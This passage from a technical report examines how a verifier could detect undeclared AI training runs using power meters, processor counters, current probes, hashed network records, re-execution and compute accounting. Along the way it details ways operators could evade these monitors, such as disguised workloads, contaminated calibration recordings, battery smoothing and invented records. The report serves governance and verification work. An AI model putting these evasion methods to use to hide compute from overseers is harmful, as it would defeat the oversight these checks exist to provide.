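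Energy storage could go further, since a battery or capacitor bank that charges during the exchange phase and discharges during calculation could in principle flatten the load the meter records. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this case. Choukse and colleagues recommend storage in each rack, combined with smoothing on the chips, to protect the grid. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that requires no change to the training software (*EasyRider*, 2026). Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that one company is developing equipment to manage the fluctuations for Nvidia servers due in 2027.

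A flat load is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. The verifier could place a meter between the storage and the chips, or meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the rhythm of training to hide it. But if the storage is inside the racks, the meter must go there too, and it loses much of the advantage of sitting outside the operator's equipment.

Large runs may also update too slowly for the current detector. The lowest frequency it covers is 0.3 Hz, or one update about every 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses update times of one to ten seconds. A verifier can look for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but a 16-second frame contains fewer than two ten-second updates, so both the frames and the windows would have to be several times longer for the detector to work equally well.

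Some training is asynchronous, meaning the chips don't all wait for each other. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for synchronous training, but they also tried three ways of classifying power records on a simulated run with a loose, wandering rhythm. These classified 47%, 59% and 100% of the records as training. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous methods have so far involved compromises in accuracy and in how reliably training converges, but they urge developers to explore less synchronous training because it would strain the power grid less.

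## Windows of a few seconds from individual processors

A facility meter adds up the power of thousands of machines, and batteries can flatten the total. A sensor on a single processor largely avoids both problems and can be used to detect training within seconds. Three studies from 2026 measured how often this works, providing the sensitivities and false-alarm rates per window that the sampling formulas require. But the verifier has to measure inside the operator's servers, and Kimpson and colleagues expect realistic agreements to rarely allow such close access.

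### Counters built into the processor

Nvidia's processors continuously measure their own activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these measurements, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and data traffic with the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the work and doesn't give access to the model's weights or data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 processor-hours, on nine processor models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as something else.

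Their detector cuts each recording into 30-second windows and describes every window with 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly the power pattern repeats. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and votes on the classification. The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the windows of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Its accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

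The detector also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari left one processor model out of the training data, accuracy on undisguised work from that model was still at least 99.4%. But the training data needs to include a variety of processors. Detectors trained on a single consumer processor model were often right less than half the time on data-center processors.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise AI training and then retrained the detector on them. After retraining, it recognized every disguise it had seen. To test it on new ones, they left each of 20 families of disguise out of the detector's training data in turn. On average, it detected 92.2% of the AI training in the omitted family. The lowest rate was 43%, for a family from an attacker who could study an earlier version of the detector. The detector caught 87% of another family from the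 same attacker.

Before retraining, the detector missed this attacker up to 94% of the time. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep the detector secret, although the operator will want to know what any equipment in its servers does. The detector did better against disguises that spread the work over several processors, catching at least 99.6% of them without having been trained on them. However, none of the tests used more than eight processors, and large training runs need thousands.

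### Why the counters need protection

All these rates assume that the counters' readings reach the verifier unaltered. The software that reads them is under the operator's control, and it could return invented values or replay those of an earlier, permitted job. As with any falsified record, a better detector would not help. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections:

- The monitoring software must read the counters through a path that the operator can't tamper with.
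- A key built into the hardware must sign the readings, with a safeguard against passing off old readings as new.
- The system must check at startup that the monitoring software is the approved version.

According to Kimpson and colleagues, protected read paths and monitoring firmware of this kind do not exist yet.

The built-in power sensor also has gaps. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared built-in readings with those of an external meter on more than 70 Nvidia processors. On the A100 and H100, both data-center chips, the sensor measured power during only 25% of the running time. The reported power of one short program varied from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which parts of it the sensor measured. The verifier's power record for these chips is therefore already a sample before anyone chooses which windows to examine.

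An external sensor can also record what the processor's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a metered wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguises.

### A probe that the verifier owns

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, so they did not need the operator's software. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the current, so it can follow changes in the current without being part of the circuit. They made five-second recordings at about ten million readings a second.

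The first 930 recordings covered ordinary work. They included inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, plus 25 other workloads, including idling, for comparison. A random forest first classified the work as AI or not, and then as training or not. On models absent from the data it was fitted to, it correctly classified 97% of the recordings as training, inference or other. Labeling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

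The verifier may not need such a fast instrument. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 95%. Most of the useful signal is at low frequencies, and the clearest sign of training is a dip in current when the processor updates the weights. The current dips because the update depends mainly on how fast data can move to and from memory, so the processor does less calculation.

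Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They tested the detector on each disguise in turn after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the other (a 95% interval across the seventeen models). The detector relies on a description of the whole five-second recording, and under that disguise the update took up only about 1% of the recording, too little to change the description.

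They therefore added a second test that looks for the update itself:

1. Average the strength of the current over 20 milliseconds at a time and find the lowest value.
2. Calculate the depth of the dip as 1 − (lowest average ÷ median strength).
3. Check whether the depth exceeds a threshold, 0.32 for this detector.
4. Check whether more than half of the signal's power around the dip lies below 10 kilohertz. This excludes dips that occur because the processor is idle.
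5. If the recording passes both checks, count it as training even if the forest called it inference.

The second test raised detection under the hardest disguise to 98–100%. Detection was still 90–100% with a forest trained without any disguised examples.

Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that the test wouldn't flag any of their recordings of inference or other work. When they instead calibrated the threshold on some of these recordings and tried the test on the rest, it added false alarms. They designed the test for a disguise they already knew, and have not tried it against an operator who knows about the test and adapts.

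### A detector that learns only the declared work

Both detectors learned from examples of training. Scher and Thiergart's proposed method needs no such examples because it measures approved work and later looks for departures from it. The first test of this method with an external sensor appears to be *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a November study by Kimpson, who also led the work on facility meters.

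Kimpson used the same type of processor and coil as Gargiulo and Kulp, and made 62 recordings totaling 23.4 hours. Apart from the non-AI work, they all used one small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating answers. Kimpson trained the detector, an isolation forest, only on recordings of these three activities. It repeatedly splits the recorded windows at random until each one is separated from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer splits, so the number of splits gives a score for how unusual a window is. Kimpson then set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work.

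The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows under each of five disguises. On a later test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the model was generating answers and 0.1% of the idle ones.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, evaluating a new five-second window every second and applying the three-in-five alarm rule described earlier. The test day contained 188 complete training episodes hidden in declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Kimpson counted all 188 as caught, including 47 that began while an alarm was already on. Among episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

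The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the processor was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The monitor raised no alarms in that half hour, though so short a test is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms per busy hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

### What each kind of alarm means

An alarm from Kimpson's detector means only that the work doesn't look like anything the operator declared, whereas an alarm from a classifier means that the work looks like training. When the processor ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a classifier raised no alarm. If the rules require operators to declare everything, the detector's alarms were correct. But the verifier would still have to find out what caused them, and a real data center runs far more than three kinds of work.

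A classifier can make the opposite mistake and flag work that the operator declared. Kimpson tested two classifiers, both trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, on three runs in which training and inference shared the processor. The first, trained only on ordinary work, caught two of the runs in every window but never caught the third. The second, also trained on examples of disguised training, caught all three runs but flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training. A classifier trained on Kimpson's own recordings, including the declared work, did nearly as well as the isolation forest. This suggests that either approach depends on good recordings from the processors under inspection.

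Comparing windows with declared work is harder to evade in principle, because hidden training has to look like one of a few specific jobs, not just avoid looking like training. In Kimpson's data, though, the scores overlapped slightly. The detector scored declared windows between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and other undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71.

### From one window to a year

The table shows how many windows give a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run in a 365-day year. We calculated these numbers by applying the formula for imperfect detectors to the measurements above. We assumed that the run keeps every processor busy, that each window lasts 30 seconds for the counters and five seconds for the probes, and that errors are independent. The last column gives the chance that an honest operator faces at least one false alarm.

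| Sensor and workload | Window sensitivity | False-alarm rate per window | Windows needed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters, all training | 98.9% | 3.06% | 28 | 58% |
| Built-in counters, new disguise by an attacker who knows the detector | 87% | 3.06% | 32 | 63% |
| Built-in counters, hardest new disguise | 43% | 3.06% | 64 | 86% |
| Current probe, ordinary training | 94% | – | 29 | – |
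| Current probe, hardest new disguise | 48% | – | 58 | – |
| Current probe, hardest new disguise, with second test | 98% | – | 28 | – |
| Comparison with declared work, five disguises | 99.9% | 0.6% | 27 | 15% |

For the current probe, the table uses the lower ends of the reported ranges. It gives no false-alarm figures for this detector because the 97% accuracy figure does not separate missed training from false alarms.

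For most of these detectors, sensitivity hardly affects the workload, while the false-alarm rate affects it much more. An honest operator would face at least one false alarm in 58% of years with the built-in counters and in 15% with the comparison method. If records are stored, the verifier can follow up on a flag by checking the records from the windows just before and after it, since a 30-day run should show up there too.

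The last row doesn't prove comparison is the best method, because the test left out the disguise that worked best against both classifiers, and none of the five disguises it included was designed to defeat this detector.

A disguise that slows training also gives the verifier more time to detect the run. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown on four models, and the hardest disguise cut training speed by 34% to 69%. A 30-day run would take 45 to 98 days if the operator couldn't add processors. With the probe's 48% sensitivity, the verifier would need 17 to 38 windows instead of 58 (own calculation). This disguise also limits which weights the operator can change, so it may not suit training a large model from scratch.

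The formula overstates the verifier's chance of detection because it assumes that errors are independent between windows. The classifier that caught two of Kimpson's three shared runs in every window and the third in none has an average sensitivity of 67%. At that sensitivity, the formula gives a 90% chance of detection with 41 windows, but auditing the whole year wouldn't catch a run that resembles the third one (own calculation).

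### Which processors to watch

Each sensor in these studies monitors one processor, so the verifier must choose which processors to record as well as when. If the undeclared run uses a tenth of the processors for 30 days, a random window from a random processor has a 0.8% chance of falling on it. Even with 99.9% sensitivity, the verifier would need 280 windows instead of 27, though the recordings would still total only 23 minutes (own calculations).

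The verifier could instead permanently monitor a few processors. If the run uses a tenth of all the processors, 22 chosen at random give a 90% chance that at least one takes part (own calculation). This works only if the operator can't tell which processors are monitored. One way to hide the choice would be to fit every server with an identical sealed housing and put working probes in only a few.

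### Short bursts and long gaps

Kimpson's monitor could catch a five-second episode because it ran continuously. A few windows scattered over the year would almost certainly miss it. A year contains 6.3 million five-second windows, and a four-minute episode fills 48 of them, so 27 random windows have about a 1 in 4,900 chance of catching any of it. For a 90% chance, the verifier would have to sample about 295,000 windows, or 4.7% of the year. If the episode fit in a single window, the verifier would have to sample 90% of the year (own calculations).

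Missing one such episode may not matter, because four minutes of training on the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier comes to about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the European reporting threshold. An operator would need more than 1,000 of these episodes to reach the threshold, and they would add up to the same 2.9 days as an unbroken run (own calculations). For random sampling, the total training time matters more than how the operator divides it, provided a window that lands on an episode contains enough of it to be recognizable.

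Sparse sampling is therefore suited to enforcing a limit on the total amount of training. Continuous monitoring is better for enforcing a ban on any training on particular processors, or for stopping a run soon after it starts.

But continuous monitoring produces many more false alarms. At Kimpson's rate of one every 8.8 hours, a single processor would set off about 990 a year, and 100,000 processors would set off more than 11,000 an hour. Even the 22 randomly chosen processors would set off about 60 a day (own calculations). Baker and colleagues suggest measuring either at random moments or at regular intervals so short that an operator couldn't practically slow down before each measurement.

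The windows must also be long enough to capture a weight update. Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained at least one complete update cycle, and every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained a full weight update. Larger models can take longer per update. Scher and Thiergart use a figure of about 6.2 seconds per batch for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. A five-second window can't contain such a cycle and would miss the moment of the update about one time in five (own calculation). Sensitivity for such models may therefore be lower than measured. The 30-second windows that Rahman and Tajdari used would contain four or five updates.

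### When the comparison recordings are wrong

Comparison with declared work depends on two sets of recordings. The detector learns what declared work looks like from the first, and the verifier uses the second to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson tested the effect of changing each set.

If the recordings leave out some of the declared work, the monitor usually becomes useless in a way that the verifier can easily see. When the recordings didn't include prompt reading, the detector flagged all prompt reading. When they contained only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the processor was idle.

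If an activity is missing from the first set, which trains the detector, but present in the second, which sets the threshold, the monitor fails without raising false alarms that would reveal the problem. Kimpson tested this with idling. The detector had not been trained on idle windows, and it gave them high scores. The threshold has to let 95% of the second set pass, so it rose from 0.63 to 0.79, above the scores of nearly all training windows. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden training episodes and raised no alarms on answer generation or idling.

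An operator could cause a similar failure by training while the verifier makes the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the second set, matching the 5% of windows that the threshold allows to exceed it, detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell to zero. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, only about a fifth as much training is needed. If the first set contains training, the detector learns to treat training as normal. A 7% share prevented detection of one kind of training, while another kind remained partly detectable until the share was much higher. In all these cases the detector flagged declared work less often than before, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that the monitor is working.

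### Keeping the recordings honest

The most direct remedy is for inspectors to control the recording, using the temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart propose. To protect the operator's secrets, the inspectors might have to live on site and have only limited communication with their home country. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors could find it difficult to be sure that the code they see is the code that runs.

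A verifier could avoid this problem by running the declared work on its own processors, as Baker and colleagues suggest, although they note that the hardware might contain a backdoor. The recordings would also have to match the operator's processors closely. In Kimpson's study, the same work sometimes looked different from day to day, even on a single processor. A detector based on about four minutes of answer generation flagged 29% of windows of that activity on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the original recording. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, which makes the comparison more reliable but requires inspectors to supervise every session.

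The verifier can also test the monitor on known training work. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while a working monitor flagged all of them. But a monitor can pass the test and still miss disguised training. When the second set contained just enough training to hide the run most like declared work, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training. To detect this kind of contamination, the verifier needs test examples that look as much like declared work as the hidden training does, even if it can build the monitor without them.

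An inspector could also check the recordings with a classifier built elsewhere. However, the classifier that had learned from disguised training flagged all of Kimpson's honest recordings of prompt reading, so an inspector who trusted it would have rejected genuine declared work.

Both sides must also trust the recording instrument. The coil is simple, but the digital equipment connected to it is harder to inspect. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an alternative for nuclear inspections, an analog circuit of about 500 simple parts that inspectors can X-ray or test one by one. Someone could still tamper with a part during manufacture or shipping.

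Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with reference objects. They can check that a warhead is real, without learning its design, by comparing its radiation signature with that of a warhead known to be genuine. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, point out that every such comparison depends on the reference being authentic. They suggest that inspectors could visit a random launch site unannounced and take the reference warhead from a missile on active duty, but they don't fully resolve how to establish a reference.

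Random selection would help less in a data center than it does with warheads. A warhead on an active missile is probably real, because the country relies on it for defense, but a processor chosen at random may be working on the run that the verifier is trying to find.

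## Network records fixed by hashes, and work that is run again

A power or current detector classifies activity by its electrical pattern, and it can give wrong results if the operator influenced the recordings it was trained on. The verifier can instead ask the operator exactly what the processors computed in a given window, then run that work again. Re-execution doesn't require example recordings of training runs, but it does require a record that the operator can't have changed since the work was done.

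### Six steps in a fixed order

A verifier who holds a record's hash can recognize the original later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same hash. To make records safe to sample, the two sides take six steps:

1. A device captures the record while the activity is going on.
2. The device hashes the record, and both sides note the time.
3. The verifier receives the hash.
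4. The verifier draws windows at random.
5. The operator reveals the records of those windows, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
6. The verifier re-executes the recorded work and compares the results.

Suppose an operator hides a 30-day undeclared run behind invented records of permitted work. If the verifier opens the records for 27 random days, it has a 90% chance of opening at least one invented record, which fails when the work is run again. Reversing two neighboring steps in the procedure can reduce that chance to zero.

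| Steps reversed | What the operator can then do |
|---|---|
| Hash before capture | Hash a record prepared in advance, then run something else |
| Handover before hash | Promise a record now and write it later |
| Draw before handover | Make sure that only the drawn days are in order |
| Reveal before draw | Choose which days the verifier sees |
| Re-execution before reveal | Copy the verifier's result into the record, unless the hash already covers the result |

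In the third row, an average of only 2.2 of the 27 drawn days fall within the run (own calculation). An operator who knew the dates in advance would need to do permitted work only on those two or three days and could train on the others.

Checks made during the work can partly reverse the order. In *SciCheck*, a scientist commits to a training run one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time and learns after each epoch which segments the verifier has drawn. After the last planned draw, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest. With ten draws, the last one comes on average 91% of the way through the run. If an operator knew that a verifier would check 27 random days in a year and saw each choice as it was made, the last 13 days would on average be free of checks, enough for a 7-day run (own calculations). The paper's remedy is to check each segment independently with a fixed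 probability. The total number of checks then varies, but past checks can't be used to predict future ones.

The operator must also hand over each hash soon after the activity it covers, because the operator can still rewrite a record before the verifier has its hash. Frequent handovers need not involve much data. The operator can build a Merkle tree by hashing the windows' hashes together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. For a day of 288 five-minute windows, the verifier receives one 32-byte hash. To prove later that a window belongs to that day, the operator reveals the window's record and nine other hashes (own calculation).

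If the verifier alone draws the windows, the operator may suspect it of picking the ones with the most valuable secrets. The two sides can draw them together instead. Each side chooses a random number and gives the other the number's hash. After both have shared their hashes, they reveal the numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. The order matters here too, because a side that saw the other's number before choosing its own could pick one that gave the result it wanted.

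### A tap on every outside link

Cankaya and colleagues worked out the first three steps for a cluster that serves a language model to customers. In their April 2026 design, every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway device. The device sits just inside the point where the operator's equipment decrypts incoming traffic, so it usually handles readable data. It hashes the contents of packets in groups and sends the verifier only the hashes.

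The design doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. The verifier trusts the processor that computes the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fiber and has no programmable parts, gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator can compute the same hashes and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. The hashes then pass through a second device, which the operator controls. This device sends them on at its own pace so that the hash processor can't signal to the verifier through their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the second device hasn't altered the hashes.

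Cankaya and colleagues avoid jointly trusted chips because such trust is hard to establish. They cite a 2026 survey, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture would be sufficient against a highly capable attacker.

### Answering a challenge

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet contains one token (a word or part of a word). The model gives one customer an answer of 120 tokens and the next an answer of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges this hash, the operator looks up the two prompts and sends them, with the recorded answers, to a secure facility. The facility runs the model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and compares their hash with the verifier's, without the verifier ever seeing the text.

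In a June version of the paper, Cankaya and colleagues add that if the operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting, however much traffic the cluster handles. At 150 tokens each, these challenges cover 480,000 tokens. At the paper's rate of 2,000 tokens a second, a single processor could generate them in four minutes, not counting the time to process the prompts and the earlier parts of the answers (own calculation).

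The operator has to store far more data than the verifier. A cluster of 100,000 processors at this rate sends 200 million tokens a second. Under the design's assumptions, each token travels in about 200 bytes of formatting, which the operator must keep because the hash covers it. The operator would therefore store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The verifier would store about 200 petabytes a year with one hash per packet, or 1.3 petabytes with one hash per 150 packets (own calculation). Putting several tokens in each packet would reduce these amounts considerably.

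Hashing packets in groups also makes it harder for the verifier to recover secret text from the hashes. If a hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could recover meaningful text of up to six tokens from its hash within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or computing one hash for every 100 packets.

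### What the taps cannot see

Because the taps sit at the cluster's boundary, an operator could train a model inside it without sending any unusual packets past them. The design is meant to make such a run useless by keeping its results inside the cluster. If the operator used the new model to answer customers, a challenge should reveal the substitution, because the declared model would give different answers.

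This works only if the taps cover every way data can leave. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical security of the building to others, although someone could walk out with the weights on a drive. Some hidden channels would also remain in the network traffic. In the worst case, they could carry a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 processors in under three days.

When Cankaya and colleagues published their gateway design, they had only simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than their example cluster would require (own calculation). They note that financial firms and regulators already use programmable network taps that handle 10 to 400 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

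Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, extends the design to checking records. The operator and the verifier each provide processors that they themselves trust. Both sets of processors repeat the work, and the two sides compare the results. To limit checking, the system randomly samples records that the operator has already committed to.

### How exactly a computer can repeat the work

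A hash matches only if the repeated work gives exactly the same output. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In a language model, this occasionally changes the next token, and every token after it may then differ. A verifier who allows for such differences also makes it easier for a dishonest operator to cheat undetected.

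Exact repetition seems achievable for inference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that common inference software gives identical results at full speed if whoever repeats the work knows enough about how it originally ran. Software emulation can reproduce the results even without the same type of Nvidia processor.

Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different models, so the verifier can't check an operator's honesty by training a second model and comparing the two. But if the operator has committed to the weights at some point in training and to the data that came next, the verifier can repeat a short stretch from there and match the original except for small rounding errors.

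### Ten segments from a training run

*SciCheck* tested this method on three types of small neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. It divides a run into segments of 50 updates. For each segment, the scientist commits to the state of the training at the start, the order of the data, and the weights at the end. The verifier repeats the segment and calculates

error = distance between recomputed and recorded end weights ÷ distance the weights moved when recomputed

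An honestly recorded segment gives an error near zero. In the tests, a forger trained for part of the run and invented the rest of the record. The recorded weights didn't change during the invented segments, which gave an error of 1. The verifier repeats segments of its own training run and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds.

If a share s of the segments is invented and the verifier checks k random ones, the forger passes only if every draw lands on a genuine segment:

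pass probability ≤ (1 − s)^k

This is the earlier miss formula, with the share of the record that was invented in place of the run's share of the year. The table compares it with the measured results for k = 10. Each measured range covers the three types of network, with 45 fabricated runs of each type at each value of s.

| Share invented (s) | Predicted pass rate, at most | Measured pass rate |
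|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 31–49% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 2–4% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on an invented segment. The exact formula predicts this for 30% of runs, but it happened in 47%. In the other run that passed, the verifier drew a suspicious segment, in which the forger had stopped training after 35 of the 50 updates. The segment's error was 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. Tolerances for networks of this type were sometimes loose because their calculations don't repeat exactly. Even so, the re-execution check wrongly rejected about 3% of their honest runs.

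A larger sample would fix the first problem. To have a 95% chance of catching a run that is one-tenth invented, the verifier needs 29 segments, which take between one and four seconds to repeat for these small networks. Fixing the second problem requires a tighter tolerance, or shorter segments so that fewer are partly genuine.

*SciCheck* also tried to detect forgeries without re-running any work, using statistics that the scientist reported for each update. The forger filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics, and none of the detectors could reliably tell these runs from honest ones. Detecting this kind of forgery therefore requires re-running work.

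The tests were easier than a real audit would be. The program chose the segments at the start of each run instead of after the commitment, which was harmless only because the forger ignored the choice. No forger tried to construct a record that would survive re-execution, although earlier research had shown that this can take less compute than honest training. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to establish both that repeating the declared work gives the claimed result and that nobody could feasibly have produced the record without doing the work. Re-execution tests only the first. For the second, they suggest additional rules, such as a verifiably random data order, but they don't know which would be enough.

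### The same check on larger models

AFTUNE, the March 2026 system by Jin and colleagues for checking a cloud provider's work, repeats parts of training runs for models with up to 14 billion weights. If a tenth of a run is invented and ten segments are checked, *SciCheck*'s formula gives a 65% chance of detection, the same as in the earlier example of a provider who tampered with a tenth of the blocks.

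A provider could also save money by skipping some of the training. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider who skipped half of the updates, and an 87.3% chance of catching one who skipped a quarter.

Checking even a small sample can take longer than the original training. The system repeats each block in a protected area of an ordinary processor, so that the customer never sees the model's weights. For a model with eight billion weights, one block takes 48 seconds, and a 5% sample is about seven blocks. Checking them one after another takes more than five minutes, while the training took about one minute on a graphics processor (own calculation). Several protected processors can share the checks.

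Recording the evidence also slowed training of this model by 21% and produced 146 gigabytes of data in 76 seconds. At that rate, a day of training would produce about 166 terabytes (own calculation). Larger blocks reduce both the slowdown and the amount of data, but each block takes longer to check.

The hashes are useful to a customer even though the provider computes them, because the blocks form a chain in which each block's output is the next block's input. The chain begins with the customer's data and a base model whose hash the provider published before the two agreed on the job. The protocol in *SciCheck* doesn't yet require such a chain, so a scientist could commit to segments of one run and submit the model from another. The verifier could prevent this by using the hashes alone to check that the weights at the end of each segment match those at the start of the next.

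### True records can leave out a run

Re-execution tests whether the declared work took place. But an operator can hide a training run by leaving it out and declaring its other work truthfully. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, declares inference on 60,000 and secretly trains on the other 40,000, which it says are idle. Every declared record is genuine, so the invented share s is zero and the pass probability is 1, even if the verifier repeats all the declared work.

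If the rules instead require declared work to fill all the chips' time, the operator must invent work for the 40,000 chips. For a secret run of 30 days, the invented work makes up 3.3% of the year's total chip time. A verifier who repeats the declared work of 69 randomly chosen chips, each for one random day, has a 90% chance of finding some of it (own calculation). This assumes that the operator can't make invented work pass re-execution.

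Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that an operator's declarations of work are accurate from verifying that a known data center has done no other large-scale work. Cankaya and colleagues' design depends on both. They expect that enough successful challenges would show that the cluster had no time or processors to spare for a hidden run. However, their taps don't measure how busy the processors were, so the verifier needs another source for that. Shavit's plan depends less on complete declarations because the chips take snapshots of whatever they are training, declared or not.

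Power meters and re-execution complement each other. A meter shows that the chips were busy, but not what they computed. When Kimpson and colleagues studied how much hidden work could fit within a given amount of energy, they had to assume that the declared work ran. Re-execution can test that assumption. It can also show how much energy the declared work needs, which leaves less room for hidden work in the metered total.

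## Accounting for all the computing time, and what gaps in the records allow

A verifier that only samples time windows can detect an undeclared run only if one of the windows overlaps it. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, describe another approach, compute accounting. The operator explains how it used its chips' computing time, and the verifier checks whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a prohibited run. The verifier then uses sampling to test the explanations.

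### Adding up the chip-hours

The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples provides 876 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours and a run of 10²⁶ takes 69 million, whether the operator uses every chip for a short time or a small share of them for months. If the verifier can account for all but 5 million chip-hours, the remainder is too small for either run (own calculations).

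The operator can account for a chip-hour by proving either what the chip did or that it could not have taken part in a large training run. The second is sometimes easy, since a chip without power can't train anything. Scher and Thiergart also suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Text inference would still work, but the groups could not exchange updates fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this setup could be ready in under a year and would not require access to the operator's code. However, it might rule out serving images and video, and advances in distributed training could make it ineffective.

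Excluding chips in this way also allows larger gaps in the records for the remaining chips. If 90,000 of the 100,000 chips are in restricted groups, a run of 10²⁵ operations has to fit on the other 10,000, where it would take up 7.9% of the year, compared with 0.79% if it were spread across all 100,000 (own calculation).

To count active chip-hours, Baker and colleagues would put an electricity meter, in tamper-evident packaging and in view of cameras, on the unit that supplies power to each server. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using a secure "guarantee processor" that issues receipts for each workload and can confirm when chips were idle or offline. The operator could then show that the receipts add up to the data center's full capacity.

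Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler version in which cloud companies would report each customer's total operations to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. The companies would calculate the totals from the number of chips and their peak speed, utilization and active time, and support them with billing records. The figures would be self-reported, and a three-day run could have ended almost six months before the report arrives.

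### How sampled checks support the total

The verifier can subtract declared work from the total only if that work really took place. It can't re-execute everything, but re-executing a random sample limits how much of the declared work could be invented. Re-executing 290 randomly chosen chip-days gives the verifier a 90% chance of catching an operator that invented the work it declared for 0.79% of its chip time, the share that a run of 10²⁵ operations needs on this cluster.

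An undeclared run can use both missing records and invented work, so the amounts of computing time they can hide add up. The table (own calculations) shows how many chip-days the verifier has to re-execute as more of the year's records go missing. It assumes that re-execution always exposes invented work.

| Share of chip time without records | Invented share that would complete a run of 10²⁵ | Chip-days to re-execute for a 90% chance |
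|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79% | 290 |
| 0.4% | 0.39% | about 580 |
| 0.7% | 0.09% | about 2,460 |
| 0.8% | none needed | no number suffices |

Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin to address this problem. If an operator could slightly violate each of a rule's two parts, the verifier could set the limit for each part at half the overall limit. The second row roughly corresponds to this rule.

Accounting in turn makes re-execution more trustworthy. An operator might try to compute a false record that passes the check, but if it has to account for all its chips, it has little computing time left to do so. However, re-execution can't detect a job that an operator has counted twice, since the job would pass both times. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier look for near-duplicates among the declared jobs and examine the declared code for calculations that serve no purpose.

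### Uncertain utilization and repeated operations

Re-execution confirms what the chips computed, but not how long it took them. The first of three methods that Baker and colleagues describe assumes that the operator worked efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per chip-hour × utilization)

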